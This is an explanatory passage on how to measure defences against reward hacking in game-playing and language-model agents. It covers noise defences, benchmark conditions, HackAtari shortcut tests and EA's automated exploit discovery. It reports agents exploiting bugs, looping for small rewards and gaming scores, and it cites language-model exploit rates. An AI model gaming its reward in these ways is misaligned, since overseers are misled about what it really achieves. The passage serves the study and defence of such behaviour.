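Even with well-chosen examples, these methods suppress legitimate discoveries along with exploits, because they restrict behaviour based on how rare it is. If people would play AlphaGo's Move 37 once in 10,000 times, as DeepMind estimated, a quantilizer choosing single moves with *q* = 0.1 would play it at most once in 1,000 opportunities. Lowering *q* to 0.0001 would let the agent play it every time, but would also let it use any exploit that people use just as rarely.

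## How can one tell what a defence achieved and what it cost?

The measured score usually falls when a defence works, because the exploit no longer brings in points, but it also falls when the defence only makes the agent clumsy. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to know where the points came from and what the agent would have done under other conditions.

### Splitting a fall in score

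Suppose an agent averages 20,000 points, of which 12,000 come from an exploit. A developer adds control noise and trains a new agent, which averages 7,000 points, none of them from the exploit.

change in measured score = change in exploit points + change in points from intended play

−13,000 = −12,000 − 1,000

The score has fallen by 65 percent, but most of the lost points came from unintended behaviour. Points from intended play fell from 8,000 to 7,000, a 12.5 percent loss of skill.

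The same score of 7,000 could also come from a much worse result. If 3,000 of those points still came from the exploit, the defence would have left a quarter of the exploit's points in place and halved the points from intended play.

Even the correct split can understate how much the defence harmed intended play. If the first agent spent half its time on the exploit, it earned its 8,000 legitimate points in the other half. The new agent can spend the whole episode on intended play, and at the first agent's rate it might have earned 16,000. A fairer comparison would be with an agent trained without noise in a version of the game that blocks the exploit directly.

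The split requires measuring success and exploitation separately. Thaman did this for language-model agents by recomputing the correct answers out of the agents' reach and checking the logs for exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes planting known exploits in environments, including a suite of text games, so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one. This method doesn't help with exploits nobody has thought of.

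Detectors for other exploits make mistakes. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) used automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games. With countermeasures, they reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled scenarios, but they found the trade-offs harder in practice, partly because of false alarms. If a detector flags 5 percent of honest episodes, the exploit will appear to remain in 5 percent of episodes even after a defence has eliminated it.

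### Training and testing with and without the defence

A fuller test is to train some agents with the defence and others without it, then test both groups with and without the defence. The table continues the invented case, assuming that an exploit earns 20,000 points each time it succeeds.

| Trained | Tested | Measured score | Points from intended play | Episodes with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
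| Without noise | Without noise | 20,000 | 8,000 | 60% |
| Without noise | With noise | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5% |
| With noise | With noise | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0% |
| With noise | Without noise | 7,800 | 7,800 | 0% |

Testing the agent without noise confirms that there is an exploit to stop and measures how much it earns. Adding noise to the trained agent shows how fragile its play is. Here the exploit becomes rare, but the agent also loses half its legitimate points because it was never trained with noise. Salimans and Chen ran this test when they added sticky actions to their trained Montezuma's Revenge agent.

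An agent that trains and plays with noise has a chance to adapt to it, and in this case it regains 3,000 of the 4,000 lost points. It could instead have learned a different exploit, or a version of the same one that tolerates noise better, and no test of an agent trained without noise would reveal either.

Turning the noise off for that agent raises its score by 800 points, so 800 of the 1,000 points lost came from noise spoiling moves during play and the other 200 from poorer learning. The exploit doesn't come back, so the developer could remove the noise after training. If it did come back, the policy would still be attempting the exploit and the developer would have to keep the noise.

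Published experiments rarely cover all four combinations. Machado and colleagues, for example, always tested their agents with the same stickiness they had trained with. A changed reward needs only two tests, because it affects the agent only during training. The developer must grade both agents on the same intended objective. The tests should also take place in the real game, since the Doom agents with the highest scores in the simulated copy did no better than random play in the real one.

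The number of training runs matters as much as the number of test episodes. In the Q\*bert experiment, the agent found the million-point bug in only one of three long training runs. If an exploit appears in a third of runs and a defence has no effect, there is a 30 percent chance that the exploit will not appear in any of three runs. With eight runs, that chance falls below 5 percent.

Within a run, an agent that never uses an exploit in 40 independent episodes could still have a true exploit rate as high as about 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In Q\*bert, the bug was worthwhile even with a success rate of 1.2 percent, and ruling out a rate that low would take about 250 episodes without the exploit.

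*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends that reports on exploit rates include the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. It also recommends giving absolute rates alongside any ratio. In one benchmark, the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent. R1-Zero's rate was 23 times as high, but about six in seven of its runs contained no exploit.

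### When training without noise works better

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that agents trained with noise often play no better under noise than agents trained without it. The title is an analogy to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind.

The experiments used small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with every reachable state listed and random numbers added to the probabilities of moving between states. This meant the game could occasionally jump to a state that the ordinary rules would not allow. Most of the agents were simple learners that store a separate value for each action in each state. Each result is an average over 500 agents, trained for 1,000 episodes.

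In several of the 60 game variants, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with it. Similarly, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones.

Agents trained without noise did better when both groups had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, while agents trained with noise tended to do better when the groups had explored different parts of the game. This relationship was moderate at most, with reported correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. The correlations should be negative given how Bono and colleagues define their measures, so one of the definitions is probably reversed.

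A low score after training with noise may therefore mean that the noise made the game harder to learn, even if a well-trained agent could play well under noise. A developer could check this by training without noise and adding it later. As a defence, though, this order has the drawback that an agent can learn fragile exploits before the noise is added. Bono and colleagues did not study exploits, and their noise disturbed the game rather than the agent's inputs. They repeated the comparison with DQN only on their simplified version of Pac-Man, and report consistent results.

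### Why published scores are hard to compare

A developer who can't do all these runs might instead compare a new agent's score with a published one. This works only if both experiments used the same conditions. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde measured how much the conditions matter by retraining Rainbow, the successor to DQN. They placed its scores on a scale from random play (0 percent) to the human world record (100 percent).

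Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20 percent. Retrained under stricter conditions, the agent had a median of 2.61 percent. These conditions were sticky actions, all 18 joystick and button combinations, and no signal when it lost a life. The difference of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8 points that separate Rainbow from DQN under matching conditions. Someone comparing scores from different papers could mistake a change of settings for years of progress, or the reverse. Because three settings changed together, we can't tell how much of the drop sticky actions caused.

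The choice of available actions also affects difficulty. Many researchers give the agent only the inputs that do something in a particular game, so it doesn't have to learn that the others are useless. A shorter list may also leave out an input required for an exploit. For some games, the list differs between versions of the standard software.

Time limits change the score of an agent that has not changed at all:

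| Time limit per episode | Rainbow's median | Rainbow's mean | Games above the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much with a 30-minute time limit as with a five-minute one. A boat that repeatedly scores by circling in a lagoon also earns six times as much under the longer limit, while a boat that finishes the race collects the prize only once. A longer limit therefore raises an exploit's score relative to intended play, even though the agent behaves in the same way.

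Comparing agents with humans can also mislead. Researchers usually use a human baseline of 13,455 points in Q\*bert, but the world record is 2.4 million. An agent that scored one million by exploiting the bug would be about 75 times as far above random play as the human baseline, but less than half as far above it as the record.

### Loops in the benchmark games

Toromanoff and colleagues also found that some agents quickly discovered a loop that gave small rewards and repeated it for the rest of training. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and the agent collected it over and over until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

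These agents trained and played with a stickiness of 0.25, so the loops occurred even under the standard form of control noise. The researchers did not train agents without noise for comparison, so it is unknown whether the noise made the loops rarer.

The loops earned poor scores, unlike the loop in the CoastRunners lagoon. This may be partly because these agents count every reward as −1, 0 or 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300 points, which the agent counts as 1, so it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. A defence that broke such a habit could raise the measured score, and a developer who expects every successful defence to lower the score would misread the result.

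Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a common set of conditions called SABER. It uses sticky actions and the full set of 18 actions, replaces the time limit with a ceiling of 100 hours, and ends an episode after five minutes without any reward. Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training episodes at fixed points in training, which stops them from reporting only the best agent they saw. SABER makes scores more comparable, but agents can still loop for small rewards, because each reward restarts the five-minute clock. To address the underlying problems, Toromanoff and colleagues suggest methods that preserve the size of rewards and explore more widely.

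### Altering the game to expose shortcuts

Removing something from a game can also show what a score depends on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) expanded the HackAtari tool to more than 200 game variations. Many make a game easier, so a player who has learned the intended skill should do at least as well as before.

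In ordinary Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from that paddle. Earlier attempts to show which parts of the screen mattered to the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be playing normally. The researchers exposed the shortcut by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. They also repeated their earlier test of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts.

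| Player | Pong | Pong, opponent stands still | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13,525 | 0 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 9,669 | 19 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 6,244 | 0 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | 460 | 2,431 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so PPO and DQN went from winning easily to losing badly. IMPALA, which used a more complex neural network, lost only three points. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, so this noise did not prevent PPO and DQN from learning the shortcut.

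The agents that relied on the opponent's paddle still won rallies as the designers intended, so this reliance is not an exploit in the sense used here. The Kangaroo result is closer to one, since those agents had learned to fight monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. Disabling the source of an exploit in this way gives a rough estimate of how many points the exploit contributes.

It can also overestimate them, because agents often fail when a game merely looks different. When the researchers coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4, although the colour doesn't affect scoring. A developer should therefore also make a change unrelated to the suspected exploit and see whether the score falls as far.

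Human players improved in 13 of the 15 games in the study, but they always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

### Training agents to find the bugs

Somebody has to suspect an exploit before they can test for it by altering the game. Game companies have begun to use reinforcement learning to find exploits that their testers haven't noticed. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues tried this at Electronic Arts (EA) on small maps from a first-person shooter (*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

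On one map, the researchers left a wall without the data that makes it solid. A conventional scripted tester never touched the wall because it followed a precomputed map of walkable routes. The learning agent received a reward for approaching its goal and a matching penalty for moving away. Early in training it wandered over the whole map, and by the end it walked straight through the wall. On another map, the researchers planted five places where a player gets stuck, and a plot of where agents ran out of time showed all five.

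The researchers planted these faults themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many unknown faults an agent would miss. A trained agent will also ignore a broken wall that isn't on its way to a reward. Bergdahl and colleagues recommend using learning agents alongside scripted tests.

To check a defence, a developer could train such an agent with the defence switched on and see which exploits it still finds. One run is unlikely to be enough, because training tends to settle on whichever exploit earns the most reward. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, a paper from EA, measured this problem on a pre-release version of the hockey game NHL 26. The agent controlled a forward trying to beat a computer-controlled goalie. It earned a reward for each goal, with smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots.

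The team ran ordinary training 20 times from different random starting points and found only two strategies. Nine runs ended with a snap shot from the left of the goal, and 11 ended with a backhand shot from the right.

As a remedy, the team changed the reward after each run. Once an agent had finished training, they let it score 100 goals and recorded its average shooting position and most common type of shot. Later agents received no reward for the same type of shot within two metres of that position. They had to find another way to score, although the game itself had not changed.

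Two separate searches of ten runs each found both of the original strategies and eight more. One search continued to 30 runs, which took 48 hours on a single computer, but only three of the last 11 runs produced a strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time. When the team showed its first results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The developers had to judge which strategies were exploits, because the method can't distinguish an exploit from a good shot.

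The agents found these strategies even though they could act only on every fifth frame and the software smoothed their stick movements to rule out superhuman reactions. At least six exploits were evidently still possible under such limits.

The search can also miss some ways of scoring. One agent shot from two places depending on where it started, and it took about a third of its shots from outside the two-metre circle, so later agents could still earn rewards for shooting from there. Some agents scored without shooting, which the team's program did not record at first.

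A second search can't prove that a repair worked, either. The two searches found partly different strategies in the same unrepaired game, so a later search may miss an exploit by chance. Replaying the old agent isn't proof, because a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make that agent fail even if a player who adapts could still exploit the weakness. The EA team concluded that human testers still have to try the old exploit by hand.
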